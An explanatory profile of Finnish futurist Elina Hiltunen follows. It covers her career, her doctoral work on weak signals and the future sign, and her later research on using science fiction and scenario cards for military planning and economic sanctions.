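# Elina Hiltunen, Finnish futurist: career, research and public work

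## Who is Elina Hiltunen, and how did she become a futurist?

Elina Hiltunen is a Finnish futurist, author and public speaker who runs her own firm, What's Next Consulting. She trained as a chemical engineer and earned a doctorate in business administration in 2010 with a thesis on early signs of change. She has since completed a second doctorate, at Finland's National Defence University, on science fiction and the future of war.

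Anyone may call themselves a futurist. Hiltunen said in an interview for Aalto University's podcast series *Leading for Interdisciplinary Creativity* that her own task is to think about the future, and that she earns her living from lectures, books and consulting. Her formula for anticipating the future is facts plus imagination. The facts come from scientific articles and from bodies such as the United Nations and Statistics Finland. Because they describe only the past and the present, she needs imagination to work out what might follow.

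Hiltunen asks clients to think about several possible futures. The formula does not produce predictions, and she does not offer any, because nobody can tell beforehand which prediction will be correct. Clients consider which futures they want and what they should do now to get there. They also consider how they would cope with the one that scares them, and whether they could prevent it. She compares the unpleasant cases to fire drills: nobody wants the fire, but people who have rehearsed for it suffer fewer casualties.

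She went further in The Futurists' *Finnishing the Future* (2023), the web version of a podcast she recorded in 2022, and called forecasts dangerous. She argued that if a president announces what will happen, people assume the president knows, watch only for that outcome and miss the signs of any other. Her wording was less strict in *Forecasting the future through 'weak signals'* (Hiltunen, 2010), an article for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body that billed her as its "in-house futurologist". She wrote there that early signs make it "possible to forecast future events", but later in the article that the future cannot be predicted. The two statements are compatible if "forecast" means only noticing a trend while it is still small, which is probably how she meant it.

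### The terms of the trade

Futures studies, or foresight, examines several possible futures so that people can prepare for them or influence which one comes about. Futurists insist on the plural "futures" because more than one is possible.

Hiltunen uses "weak signal" to mean a first sign, visible today, of a change that may become important, and "emerging issue" to mean the change itself at an early stage. In an example from her 2010 article, a German company had begun to rent out children's clothing by the month, and an American one rented dogs to people who wanted company on a run. News of either company is a weak signal. The emerging issue would be a wider move towards renting things that people used to own, though Hiltunen admits that a weak signal can also point to a novelty that fades. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, which Hiltunen (2007) set out to correct in *Where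 Do Future-Oriented People Find Weak Signals?* Dufva (2019) makes the same distinction as Hiltunen in *What is a weak signal?*, written for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra.

A megatrend is a large, slow change that is already visible, such as population ageing. Hiltunen told Aalto University about an article in which the head of a big company gave globalisation as an example of a weak signal. She reacted, "Come on, that's a mega trend", and the mistake prompted her to look for a plainer way to explain weak signals.

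A wild card is a surprising event with large effects, such as a volcanic eruption that closes a continent's airports. On the website of Teknologiateollisuus, the Finnish technology industry federation, Hiltunen warns against confusing wild cards with "grey rhinos", events that were visible all along and surprise people only because nobody reacted in time.

Finally, a scenario describes one possible future and is used alongside other scenarios, not as a forecast. A colleague of Hiltunen's compared scenarios to wind tunnels. A carmaker uses a wind tunnel to see how a car behaves under different conditions, and an organisation can use scenarios to test its strategy in the same way.

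### From polymers to weak signals

Hiltunen studied chemical engineering at the Helsinki University of Technology. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Elina Hiltunen* dates her master's degree to 1996 and lists polymer science, technical chemistry and environmental protection among her subjects. She did the work for her master's thesis, on polymer science, at the oil company Neste. The factory's machines were big and loud, and she disliked the work clothes. The experience convinced her that she did not want to be a chemist, but she did not know what she wanted to do instead.

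In 1995, Hiltunen joined the first intake of International Design Business Management (IDBM), a programme that brought together students of technology, business and design from separate Helsinki institutions. She had applied to the city's art and design university, to study photography and ceramics as she remembers it, but had not got in, and she saw IDBM as a "sneaky way" to take courses there. She regarded the business courses as the compulsory part, which she finds funny now that she is a doctor of economics.

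She first learned about scenarios on this programme, and she loved them. In 2022, the hosts of The Futurists asked how long ago she had realised she wanted a career studying the future, and she said 25 years. That would be about 1997, between the IDBM course and the start of her doctorate.

Hiltunen was IDBM's first assistant, on a short contract at the Helsinki School of Economics, when her boss passed on a message from the professor that she could start a PhD or lose the job. Jobs were scarce, so she started. This reads like a story she has told many times, and her earlier account is more restrained. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010), she wrote that her doctoral studies were "due to one man", her former boss Markku Salimäki, and thanked him for pushing her into the project. She did not mention a threat of dismissal,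 but people would rarely include one in acknowledgements.

Hiltunen enrolled in 1998. She found her topic in a course at the Finland Futures Research Centre, part of the Turku School of Economics, where she heard the term "weak signal" and liked it immediately. She recalls that her colleagues at the business school did not quite understand what she was doing. From 1999 to 2001 she interviewed Finnish futurists, as well as product and service developers at two companies, about how they looked for weak signals.

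Hiltunen then took a four-year break. When she returned in 2006, her material was out of date, so she started over. She credits the old interviews with giving her the idea for the international survey of futurists she ran in 2007. The second attempt went much faster than the first. The thesis consists of a long summary and five articles, and the articles that carry dates run from November 2006 to May 2008.

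Hiltunen defended her thesis, *Weak signals in organizational futures learning* (2010), on 22 June 2010, according to Aalto University, which lists Liisa Välikangas as supervising professor. The School of Economics and the University of Technology had by then become part of Aalto, so biographies that name different institutions for her degrees are usually referring to the same ones. When The Futurists asked who had influenced her, she chose the opponent at her defence. The name is missing from the published transcript, but of the two examiners, the futures scholar Sohail Inayatullah seems more likely.

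### Nokia, Finpro and Aalto

The dates of Hiltunen's jobs are less clear than those of her studies. In April 2010 she listed her workplaces since 1998, apart from the School of Economics, as the Helsinki University of Technology, the Finland Futures Research Centre and Nokia. Her 2007 report shows that she was at the research centre while she ran her survey there, between February and April of that year. In it she thanks the centre and its postgraduate programme for funding her studies. It is unclear when she joined and left the centre.

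The start years for Hiltunen's later roles come from *Elina Hiltunen*, a sales page by the speakers' agency Champions Speakers. According to the page, she joined Nokia as a futurist in 2008 and the trade promotion organisation Finpro as a senior foresight specialist in 2010. She became Executive in Residence at Aalto in 2013 and senior future advisor to the consultancy Ellun Kanat in 2018. The page gives no end dates, and it misspells Finpro, which casts doubt on its accuracy.

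Other documents support parts of this sequence. In April 2010, Hiltunen named Nokia but not Finpro among her employers, which is consistent with Finpro hiring her later that year. *Weak signal based foresight service* (Pirinen, 2010), a thesis from June 2010, describes the Finpro service of that name as recently launched. Before Hiltunen worked at Finpro, it adopted a tool that she and a company called Data Rangers had made for employees to collect weak signals. She then joined the foresight team that sorted those signals.

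She seems to have stayed at Finpro for a few years at most. Her report on the Finpro process appeared in the Journal of Futures Studies in September 2011, and Action Foresight's *Elina Hiltunen*, a later interview, introduces her as director of What's Next Consulting. The Lifeboat Foundation biography, which dates from November 2012 or later because it mentions a book published that month, lists Finpro as a former employer with which she still cooperated.

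The same biography describes "Executive in Residence" as "visiting professor". Champions Speakers and the other agencies that advertise her don't use that description, so "Executive in Residence" is the safer title. The post was at Aalto's School of Arts, Design and Architecture, the successor to the art and design university that had turned her down as a student. She was a doctoral student at the National Defence University, and Journal of Information Warfare's *Elina Hiltunen* lists her in the university's Department of Leadership and Military Pedagogy.

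### Working for herself

Hiltunen founded What's Next Consulting in 2007, according to *Elina Hiltunen*, a speaker profile on fellow futurist Gerd Leonhard's website. This fits her own estimate in the Aalto interview, recorded after Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, that she had had the company for "maybe 18 years". She therefore started the company before her jobs at Nokia and Finpro, and returned to working for herself afterwards. It is uncertain how much consulting she did in between, though in June 2010 she was writing about her "work as a consultant" in the present tense.

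She attributes going back mostly to her temperament. She has trouble with authority and dislikes rules, apart from those that everyone has to obey. She found big organisations too bureaucratic and slow, and she got bored. She also concluded that an employee is "only one small part of the machine", which the owners can throw away, so she decided to invest in skills that would be hers wherever she worked.

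The company sells keynote speeches, strategy consulting, scenario work and trend reports. It also spots and analyses weak signals for clients and writes stories set in the future. A-Speakers' *Elina Hiltunen* advertises four keynotes, on ten megatrends, foresight methods, future jobs and skills, and AI. Her clients are companies and government institutes, and she says she has spoken at all of Finland's biggest companies.

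She told The Futurists that her speeches were something like stand-up comedy combined with futures, and that she hoped clients did not hire her only as the clown. She includes jokes because the content would otherwise be too sad. Whatever subject the client has requested, such as health, travel or logistics, she opens with climate change and biodiversity loss. One of her examples is a large LED display she saw at a railway station. According to a notice, it was out of order because of the heat of the hottest summer since 1937. She uses this example because most people associate climate change with melting glaciers and extreme weather, and she wants audiences to look for the small failures climate change will cause in their own business.

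Her strategy work is less visible to outsiders. She calls it very systematic, as befits an engineer, and says she has her own methods. One is to show product developers pictures of weak signals without explanation and see what ideas come up. She also sits on the board of a company she does not name, and the board sets aside about 15 minutes of each meeting for weak signals. She says this has produced quite a few good ideas, but her account is the only evidence, as with most results that consultants report.

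In March 2021 Hiltunen also started a publishing company, Saageli, which publishes her own books. This matters a little when agencies advertise her by the number of books she has written, because she accepted the Saageli books for publication herself.

### The Forbes list

Agencies also advertise Hiltunen as one of Forbes's 50 leading female futurists. Cindy Wagner, an editor at the consultancy AAI Foresight, describes the list as an article by Blake Morgan that Forbes.com posted on 5 March 2020 for Women's History Month. Morgan, a speaker and author on customer experience, started from an existing list by Ross Dawson and included herself. Nothing in Wagner's description suggests a jury or a ranking, so a place on the list is one writer's recommendation.

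Wagner does not mention Hiltunen. The evidence that Morgan included her comes from sources with something to promote, among them Gerd Leonhard, A-Speakers and Champions Speakers. They agree, but they may well have worked from the same biography, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Some versions also inflate the claim. Champions Speakers drops the word "female" and puts her among the top 50 futurists in the world, while The Futurists call her "top-ranked". Irish Tech News' *Finnishing the Future, Futurist insights with Elina Hiltunen*, from October 2022, credits the honour to Fortune in one paragraph and to Forbes in the next. Fortune is almost certainly a mistake for Forbes.

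## What did her doctoral research establish about weak signals?

Hiltunen's doctoral research mainly produced conceptual distinctions rather than empirical findings. Three of the five articles in her thesis discuss what a weak signal is and how it relates to the underlying change. The other two report a survey of futurists and a trial of a tool for showing weak signals to employees. Neither study measured whether people who use weak signals anticipate change better than people who do not.

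Hiltunen wanted to clear up a confusion that began with Igor Ansoff, the strategy scholar who brought weak signals into management in 1975. Ansoff argued that a firm that waits for adequate information will keep being surprised by crises, but that a firm cannot plan in any detail if it acts on vague information. He advised firms to monitor weak signals at low cost at first and commit more as the information improved. He defined weak signals as "warnings (external or internal), events and developments", which included both the signs of a change and the change itself. Later writers stretched the definition further. In 1999 the Finnish futurist Mika Mannermaa used "weak signal" and "wild card" as synonyms. When Maisa Moijanen reviewed the mainly Finnish literature in 2003, she found that researchers agreed only that a weak signal is the first sign of a possible change.

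This matters to an organisation that asks its staff for weak signals, because one employee may bring a newspaper cutting and another a list of catastrophes. Hiltunen was interested in what the organisation does with this material. She used the term "organizational futures learning" for the whole process of collecting present evidence about possible futures, sharing it, interpreting it and using it in strategy and products. The term is in the title of the thesis, but she developed the concept last, after she had designed the study, and she could not get access to organisations to watch them learn. She therefore used the concept to frame the five articles and did not test it.

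### Wild cards and slow changes

In *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* (2006), Hiltunen asked how fast the events that other writers had called wild cards actually happen. She reclassified the move from horse to car and the doubling of the human lifespan as gradual changes, because new technology takes a long time to get from the laboratory into everyday use, and anyone paying attention can see it coming. Asteroid strikes and the attacks of 11 September 2001 remained wild cards. To illustrate the difference, she noted that a family has some time to prepare for a death from incurable cancer but none for the same loss in a car crash.

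She concluded that most of the supposed wild cards were really gradual changes. The version of her table in the thesis summary only partly supports this. Of its 15 examples, she labels seven as gradual, four as wild cards and four as both. She warned that the classification was subjective, and her argument does not depend on the count.

Hiltunen also objected to calling wild cards improbable. People tend to call an event improbable when it does not fit the way they already think, so the label may reflect their assumptions more than the event's likelihood. She drew on Ansoff's idea that information has to pass three filters before it affects a decision. An organisation must be looking in the right place, its managers must be able to take the information seriously, and the most powerful of them must let it influence the decision. On this view, much of what people call surprise results from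 a failure at one of these filters.

At this stage she had not fully separated weak signals from emerging issues. The 2006 article describes weak signals as small "issues and events", a usage she later argued against. When she summarised the article for the thesis, she changed the wording to "signals of issues and events".

### The future sign

A newspaper story led Hiltunen to distinguish more carefully between how visible a signal is and how widespread the thing it describes is. In 2006, Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's main daily, reported that 12 shops of the clothing chain H&M had started selling second-hand clothes as "vintage", at about the same price as new ones. Hiltunen wanted to call the story a weak signal. The story was easy to see, since it filled a quarter of a page in a newspaper that one in five Finns read, but the practice it described was still weak, because 12 shops were only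 about 1% of the chain.

Her solution, in *The Future Sign and Its Three Dimensions* (2008), borrows from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He divided a sign into an object, the form that stands for it and the sense someone makes of that form. A real dog is an object, the word "dog" is a form, and what a listener understands by the word is the sense. The three corresponding dimensions of Hiltunen's future sign are the issue, the signal and the interpretation.

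In the H&M case, the issue is the sale of second-hand clothes by an ordinary fashion chain. Hiltunen measures an issue by something like the number of events, and 12 shops out of 1,196 is a low score. The signal is the newspaper story. She measures signals by their number and visibility, and this one was quite visible in Finland but minor worldwide. The interpretation is how clearly the receiver understands what the sign means for the future. She scored it low because she could not tell whether every H&M shop would follow, whether other chains would, or whether consumer businesses would begin to take recycling more seriously.

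She then treats the three scores as coordinates in a cube and measures the strength of the sign as its distance from the corner where all three are zero. H&M's vintage clothes are fairly close to that corner. Nokia's growth into a global company, her example of a strong sign, is far from it. More than half of Nokia's employees worked outside Finland, the press covered its expansion heavily, and she easily concluded that the company would stay international.

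The cube works better as a checklist than as a measure, because shops, newspaper stories and degrees of understanding have no common unit for calculating a distance. Hiltunen says she never meant it to give exact values. Publicity alone can also make a sign stronger even when almost nothing is happening, which is a more awkward problem.

Her reply to this is the best argument for the model. She uses "hype" for cases where reports outpace the issue, as in the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s, and "censorship" for cases where something is happening but someone suppresses the reports. An organisation that only counts weak signals will overrate the first kind of change and miss the second. Assessing the signal and the issue separately gives it a chance of noticing both.

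### How signals travel

Hiltunen then worked with Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, to describe how the three dimensions affect one another over time. Their paper, *The Signification Process of the Future Sign*, came out in 2007, before the article it builds on. The process starts when an issue emerges and leaves traces that people can observe directly, which Hiltunen and Kuusi call primary exosigns. Someone notices a trace and forms a view of it, called an endosign. That person can then act on the issue or tell other people about it. The resulting article or phone call is a secondary exosign, which its readers or listeners then interpret.

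One of their examples is an object from space heading for Earth. An astronomer sees a small spot of light, researchers judge that it may be dangerous, and newspapers report their assessment. Other people read those reports and write more articles, so the number of reports can grow without any new observations of the object. If somebody then destroys the object with a hydrogen bomb, the issue disappears.

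The way people interpret a sign can change what happens next, though not everyone is in a position to act. Abolishing capital punishment, for example, normally takes a community rather than a single citizen. An issue that one organisation could have dealt with early on may later require many organisations, or be beyond anyone's control.

Hiltunen had first-hand experience of an inaccurate secondary sign. In May 2009 she and her friend Minna Takala held a "Hugging Monday" at Nokia, where they hugged employees and handed out cheerful notes. The magazine Talouselämä mistook it for a nationwide event, so a company that filed the article as a weak signal would have recorded a national campaign instead of two people's event at Nokia. The issue was dated 30 April, so the journalist presumably wrote the article before the event, which may explain the mistake.

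### Where futurists look

In 2007 Hiltunen surveyed futurists about where they find weak signals. She first tested the questionnaire at the Finland Futures Research Centre, where 20 of the 44 people on the mailing list answered. The international survey, for which she used futurists' mailing lists, her own contacts, conference speakers and web links, received 121 responses. She excluded one person with no experience of futures work and two who had not stated their experience. Of the remaining 118, about half called themselves futurists, 46% had more than 15 years' experience and 82% lived in Europe or North America.

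Nobody knows how many people received the invitation, so the survey has no response rate. Hiltunen also could not draw a random sample, because the profession has no clear boundaries. The results describe the people who answered, and she says any generalisation from them is speculative.

Respondents picked the two areas of life they followed most closely and ticked good sources for each from a list of 36. Scientists and researchers came first overall, followed by futurists, colleagues, academic journals and reports from research institutes. The order varied by area, with politicians coming top for political change but near the bottom for everything else. Some areas had very few respondents. Only 12 people gave sources for politics, compared with 76 for society and culture. Hiltunen built the overall list by combining the rankings from each area rather than the votes, so those 12 people seem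 to have had as much influence on it as the 76.

The abstract in the university's record of Hiltunen's thesis describes the result as a preference for "one's personal contact network". This goes further than the survey, because the questionnaire's "human sources" included scientists, politicians and artists, and respondents were not asked whether they knew any of them personally. Human sources were only slightly ahead of printed and online ones.

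The low rankings are more surprising because, if weak signals are first signs, futurists might be expected to favour the places where ideas first appear. Hiltunen compared their answers with a model by the information scholar Chun Wei Choo, in which new ideas surface early in art, science fiction, the fringe press, patent applications, dissertations and academic journals. Her respondents ranked academic journals fourth, but science fiction 16th, the fringe press 20th, patents 32nd and dissertations 33rd. Blogs, which she recommends herself, came 19th. These futurists seem to have got many of their signals after scientists or other futurists had worked on them.

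Hiltunen drew two lessons from this that are in tension. She advised organisations to "scan the scanners", meaning to follow futurists and others who look for change, but she also warned that futurists who follow one another may develop "collective blindness". She sensibly recommended that organisations keep some independent means of scanning as well. The survey doesn't show how much of each they need, because it asked which sources people thought were good, not which had led them to anticipate something correctly.

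### The Futures Window

The fifth article describes the Futures Window, a way of showing weak signals to employees. Screens in canteens, lifts and other places where people pause show pictures of new inventions and strange things happening now. Employees are meant to send in pictures, and a "futures reporter" edits them. Hiltunen chose pictures because people take them in faster than text and because unfamiliar ones attract attention.

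She tested the idea at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, with a futures programme led by its chief research scientist, Sirkka Heinonen. Each of the two trials used a show of 48 pictures that lasted about eight minutes. The first took place at two seminars in late 2006, where participants also used the pictures in a group exercise to think of products and services people might want in the future. For the second, in early 2007, VTT projected the show onto a glass wall in one of its buildings for a week.

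Hiltunen then asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Futures Window gave me new ideas about the future". She got answers from 30 of the 74 seminar participants, and from 39 of the 280 people she emailed after the second trial. Most agreed that the pictures had triggered thoughts about the future, and most liked the idea of screens in VTT's canteens, though they were less keen on the lobby.

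This is evidence of approval, but the questionnaires could not show whether anyone went on to notice a change earlier or make a better decision. After the second trial, 86% of those contacted did not reply, and people who had enjoyed the pictures may have been more likely to reply. VTT is a research organisation, and its staff are probably more receptive to odd inventions than most people. The trials also left out a central part of the idea, because the employees did not send in their own pictures.

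Hiltunen found that people best remembered pictures that provoked an emotion, including manipulated images of human beings and a picture of a cat. This suggests a further difficulty, since a memorable picture may not matter for the future. Hiltunen and Heinonen returned to the method in a joint article in 2012.

### Laughter at the coffee table

Hiltunen also had a quicker test, which came from her professional work rather than the five articles. Someone mentions a new idea at the coffee table and watches how colleagues react. The idea may be a weak signal if they laugh, insist it will never happen or start to wonder about it. It may also be a weak signal if nobody has heard of it or if it touches on something people avoid talking about. She did not claim that the list was scientific.

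The test treats these reactions as signs that an idea conflicts with what people take for granted, which is Ansoff's filter of managers' mentality on a small scale. Futurists have such assumptions too, and Hiltunen misjudged both car navigators and camera phones. But colleagues also laugh at bad ideas, so the test can show that something is new to a group of people but not whether it will be important.

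Hiltunen wants many signals that point the same way. She draws on another Finnish researcher, Tuomo Kuosa, who likened the work to a jigsaw puzzle. On its own, a news story about a robotic suit that makes soldiers stronger could be a curiosity. Together with stories about a bionic hand and a bionic contact lens, it suggests a future in which people are partly machines, and one in which patients with spinal injuries get better care.

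Clusters of signals can also mislead. Ten articles based on one press release amount to a single signal. The remedy in Hiltunen's work with Kuusi is to trace each report to a direct observation, and she tells organisations to do this. But her outline for strategy work omits this step. In it, employees collect signals, and the organisation groups them into possible trends, builds scenarios from the trends and tests its strategy against the scenarios.

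TrendWiki, the software she developed with Data Rangers, follows the same outline. Anyone in the organisation can submit an observation, and users then combine observations into trends, which they can tag and evaluate. Finpro's employees collected signals in much the same way. By contrast, Hiltunen found that managers at many of the organisations she worked with as a consultant gathered a few "signals" just before a strategy session, kept them secret and used them to justify what they had already decided.

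### Objections

The most obvious objection is that most weak signals never develop into anything significant. Hiltunen accepts that an emerging issue may turn out to be a passing fluctuation, and that people can judge a single signal's worth only in hindsight. But hindsight also makes success stories poor evidence. After the attacks of September 2001, people could find earlier articles that had named the World Trade Center as a likely target or discussed suicide attacks from the air. Nobody had kept a list of equally plausible warnings about things that never happened. The thesis does not include a fair test, which would record many signals in advance and later count how many had developed into something significant.

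She defends weak signals as useful even when they don't come true, because they can prompt "what if" questions, loosen people's assumptions and inspire new products. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about creativity, and the approval of most of the 69 people who answered her questionnaires at VTT is weak evidence for it.

Later scholars have also criticised the assumption that weak signals grow linearly into trends, regardless of who perceives them. Pierre Rossel had raised part of this criticism by 2007, while Hiltunen was still working on her thesis. He argued that no object or phenomenon is "sending messages to us", and that people who identify a weak signal bring their own hopes and fears to it.

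Hiltunen's interpretation dimension partly answers this objection. It makes the receiver part of the sign, so the H&M story could be a weak sign for her and a stronger one for somebody in the clothing trade. The process she described with Kuusi isn't linear either, because people's reactions can strengthen an issue or end it. She had already met the objection in 2000, when she and two others wrote a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, on what Finnish futurists meant by a weak signal. The statements the futurists supported least included that a signal is independent of its interpreter and that an important one grows stronger by itself.

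But she confines perception to one dimension of the cube. She calls the signal and the issue objective because anyone could in theory see and count the reports and the events. Before anyone can count them, however, someone has to decide which events belong together. The 12 H&M shops might be an early case of mass-market recycling, of a fashion for old styles, or of a chain trying out a new label. Each reading would group them with different events and produce a different count. Choosing between these readings is already an interpretation, and her model doesn't account for it. The third dimension therefore answers the complaint that she ignored the receiver, but not the harder part of Rossel's objection.

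Hiltunen seems to have been aware of the gap. She called the future sign a "first draft" and suggested combining her model with methods such as Causal Layered Analysis, which examines the assumptions and metaphors beneath an issue. She wrote that she had discovered these methods only late in the writing.

### Who took it up

Hiltunen reports that by the time she finished her thesis, iKnow, a European research project on identifying weak signals that began in 2008, had used the future sign in its successful application for EU funding. She also reports that some larger Finnish companies and public bodies were using TrendWiki and that multinational companies had used the Futures Window, but she does not say what any of them gained. Her simplest distinction, between a sign and the change it points to, has probably spread furthest. Sitra, the innovation fund, uses her definition of a weak signal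 in a 2025 guide.

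## How does she use science fiction to think about future wars?

Hiltunen went to Finland's National Defence University to take a second doctorate, on how defence organisations can use science fiction to anticipate war. She sat her first exam there on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People found the topic strange and she had to keep explaining it, as she had with weak signals. She told the Aalto University podcast that the weirder a subject is, the more it interests her.

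In the same interview she said she had just defended the thesis. She probably did so in the second half of 2025, because an author biography published that June with *Envisioning New Ways to Use Economic Sanctions and Weaponisation in the Future*, by Hiltunen, Aalto and colleagues, still described her as working on it.

For the thesis she read science fiction published by armed forces and made tools to help the Finnish Defence Forces write their own. She also studied the role of time in war. Her articles from these years cover the same subjects, and she wrote most of them with Aki-Mauri Huhtinen, a professor of military leadership at the university. The articles are about stories, except for *The Holistic Framework of Time for Warfare* (2025), in which the two consider how natural laws, inventions, international agreements, religious beliefs and the body's own clocks affect the way people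 see and handle time.

### Why science fiction?

Hiltunen's formula for anticipating the future is facts plus imagination, and science fiction is one way to add the imagination. A writer can start from a real technology and work out how people might live with it, or use it in war, several decades from now.

*Science fiction*, a short encyclopedia entry by Hiltunen and Huhtinen (2025), describes a method that the futurist Brian Johnson calls science fiction prototyping. A group bases a story on scientific facts, then develops and revises it together. Engineers build a prototype, an early version of a product, to find out what is wrong with it. A story can serve the same purpose for a technology that nobody can build yet. The entry names Intel, Nike and NATO among the organisations that already use science fiction in planning and innovation.

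In the sanctions paper, Hiltunen and her colleagues compare science fiction with two more conventional methods. Trend analysis extends past patterns into the future, so it can miss a break from them. A Delphi survey seeks agreement among experts, so it may lose odd observations made by only one of them. Hiltunen and her colleagues also think people accept imagination more readily in science fiction. This seems right, since an officer who would hesitate to put a strange idea in a forecast can put it in a story.

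Hiltunen made a weaker argument in the podcast, where she said that pretty much every technology in use today had already appeared in science fiction. But people remember the ideas that came true and forget the rest, as they do with weak signals.

Fiction also influences engineers, as Hiltunen pointed out in her opening-day keynote at the Futures Conference in Turku in June 2025. The keynote explored technological threats and possibilities through science fiction. The conference, on the futures of technologies, had 330 participants from 39 countries, according to Finland Futures Research Centre's *Futuuri 2/2025* (2025). Richards (2025), in *Imagining Futures*, reports her saying that imagination and technology shape each other, with examples from literature, film and defence strategy.

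If engineers build something because they read about it in science fiction, the writer gave them the idea rather than predicting something that would have happened anyway. That difference may not matter to a company looking for new products, but it should matter to an army trying to work out what an enemy might do, because the enemy may take its ideas from different books.

### NATO's twelve stories

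NATO has used science fiction to think about war, as have armed forces and defence organisations in Canada, the United States, Britain, France and Australia. In February 2026, Coventry University (2026) announced *Creative Futures*, a collection about the next 100 years of defence and security that its researcher Allen Stroud made with the British government's defence laboratory.

In *Science fiction in military planning*, Hiltunen and Huhtinen (2024) observed that few people had analysed such stories in depth. They chose to analyse *Visions of Warfare 2036*, a 2016 report from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for developing future warfare. The report's 12 stories cover subjects from genetically manipulated soldiers to AI-generated warfare.

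Hiltunen and Huhtinen analysed the 12 stories partly by hand and partly with Atlas.ti, a program for qualitative coding, in which researchers label passages by what they contain so they can compare the same element across texts. They identified the basic elements of the stories and found that the stories were "somewhat similar to each other".

If the stories are alike, an organisation that tests its plans against all 12 learns little more than it would from one or two.

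The finding applies only to this report. The stories may resemble one another because their writers worked from the same brief, and another army's collection could be more varied. The result also depends on the labels, because a broad one such as "hostile state" can group stories that a narrower one would separate.

Commercial fiction may have a similar problem. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, reviews three popular novels published since 2015 about a war between the United States and China. Jacobsen picked them for their common subject, so they are not a fair sample of war novels, but they suggest that writers are drawn to a war that strategists already worry about.

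Hiltunen and Huhtinen responded by designing the Military Science Fiction Scenario Card, which is meant to produce more diverse stories. In the podcast, Hiltunen described what seems to be a version of it, a tool that draws seven cards at random to set the frame for a story. She said the cards decide things such as the enemy, the target and the technology. A person or an AI program then writes the story.

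As a made-up example, suppose a writer draws a private military company as the enemy, a country's food supply as the target and driverless lorries as the technology. The writer has to explain why a company would want to stop food deliveries, what it could do to the lorries, and whether anyone would recognise the result as an attack. The writer also has to decide whether the army, the police or the firm that runs the lorries should deal with empty supermarkets. A planner who began with tanks and borders would probably not consider that question.

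The random draw matters because people who choose for themselves tend to pick combinations that already make sense to them. But the draw can only combine what someone has written on the cards, so an enemy that nobody thought of will never come up. Writers can also use the same plot whatever they draw.

Hiltunen and Huhtinen could test whether the card works by coding stories written with it and comparing them with NATO's 12. The abstract of their article mentions no such comparison.

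### Influence operations and sanctions

Hiltunen and Huhtinen had already published a longer method in 2022, in *Future of Information Influence Operations*. The paper is about attempts to sway opinion in another country, which the internet and social media have made easier. Their method combines scenarios, random selection and story writing. They used it to think about future operations and ways to counter them.

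The sanctions paper applies a slightly modified version of this method to economic sanctions (government restrictions on trade or finance) and to "weaponisation" (using ordinary things, such as energy supplies or smartphones, to harm an opponent). Hiltunen and Huhtinen worked on it with Mika Aalto, who heads the Chemical Industry Federation of Finland, and Mika Hyytiäinen of the National Defence University.

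The four began by describing two versions of an imaginary Country X in 2050. In the "Black world", the climate is on course to be 5°C warmer by 2100, food is short and the government is authoritarian. In the "Green world", countries have held warming to 1.5°C, and Country X is an ageing democracy that relies on advanced technology. The group then listed seven functions that the Finnish authorities consider vital to society, such as defence and psychological resilience, and eight technologies that could become important. They chose one item from each list, internal security and robotics, though they note that they could have picked the pair at random.

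In both versions, an enemy can stop exporting robots, chips and raw materials to Country X, or withhold software updates. A manufacturer could also switch off its robots remotely. The effects depend on what the robots do. In the Black world, they guard prisons and watch the population, so disabling them would increase the unrest and might help citizens remove their leader. In the Green world, robots work in farming, care homes and rescue services, so the same attack could stop the whole society from functioning and kill people.

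The group therefore recommends that Country X learn to make and maintain its own robots, recycle components and print spare parts. It also points out that a society with outdated technology would hardly notice an import ban.

This contrast is the paper's most interesting result, because it shows that the same sanction can threaten a dictator in one country and hospital patients in another. It also follows quite directly from the assumptions, since the authors made the Green world dependent on robots before they asked what would happen if the robots stopped.

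### The case for bad futures

Hiltunen says that studying war has made her concentrate on negative futures. She defends this focus by arguing that a bad scenario will probably harm an unprepared organisation more than a good one would. For that reason, she compares thinking about bad scenarios to holding fire drills.

As an example from her own work, she told the podcast that an American futurist had asked for scenarios of Donald Trump's second term, and she sent two. In one, the United States formed a coalition with Russia and North Korea. She remembers the reaction as roughly "come on, what are you thinking about". She said this scenario was "almost already happening".

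"Almost" is a loose description, since a friendlier American policy towards Russia is some way from a coalition that includes North Korea. The reaction to the scenario is more telling than the partial match, because it shows how people can dismiss a bad scenario as unpleasant or absurd without asking what they would do if part of it came true.

The sanctions paper contains a better example, although it doesn't involve science fiction. Finland's 2023 national risk assessment included the possibility that another state would put pressure on the country by directing migrants to its border. In November 2023, Russian officials reportedly helped more than 900 asylum seekers without the necessary papers reach the border. An ordinary government document had already described the threat, so the example suggests that imagining bad futures can be worthwhile, but not that doing so requires fiction.

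The comparison with a fire drill also requires more of Hiltunen's method than she acknowledges. A drill helps because people practise a particular response to a known danger until they can find the exit without thinking, which they can't learn by reading about a fire. A story about driverless lorries could be as useful, but only if somebody uses it to design an exercise, build up a reserve of food or change who is responsible for deliveries.

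### Do the stories improve preparedness?

The sanctions paper comes closest to testing the method. It asks whether the tool could produce technology-focused scenarios of sanctions and whether such scenarios had value, and it answers yes to both. It reports that the tool made the researchers look at sanctions from a new standpoint and gave them ideas that might not have arisen otherwise.

They may be right, but the four people who judged the tool were the same four who had used it, and two of them had invented it. They did not ask a second group to work on the same problem without the tool, so they could not tell which ideas came from it. Some of the ideas needed no special method. The authors call one of them, restricting exports of robots and their parts, "self-evident".

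They acknowledge other limits. The tool produces only what its users can imagine, and a larger group with more time would probably have come up with something else. They tried only one of the 56 possible combinations of seven functions and eight technologies. They call the method "not replicable" in one place and "reproducible" in another, apparently meaning that anyone can follow the steps but nobody will get the same stories.

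The fiction may also have added little. The paper's two narratives have no characters or plot. They describe conditions in Country X, much as an ordinary scenario would, and most of the differences between the two worlds are already in the table the group drew up beforehand. The paper mentions in one sentence an attack that causes a robot to hand out the wrong medicine. A story about a nurse working with that robot might have shown something the table did not, such as how long the nurse would take to suspect sabotage.

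Even if the method does produce more ideas, a defence ministry cannot prepare for all of them. Early on, the paper lists six criteria for assessing a possible weapon, including how accurately it hits its target, how quickly it takes effect and whether its user can adjust it. But it does not rate the attacks on robots by these criteria, which would have shown which ones deserved money and attention first.

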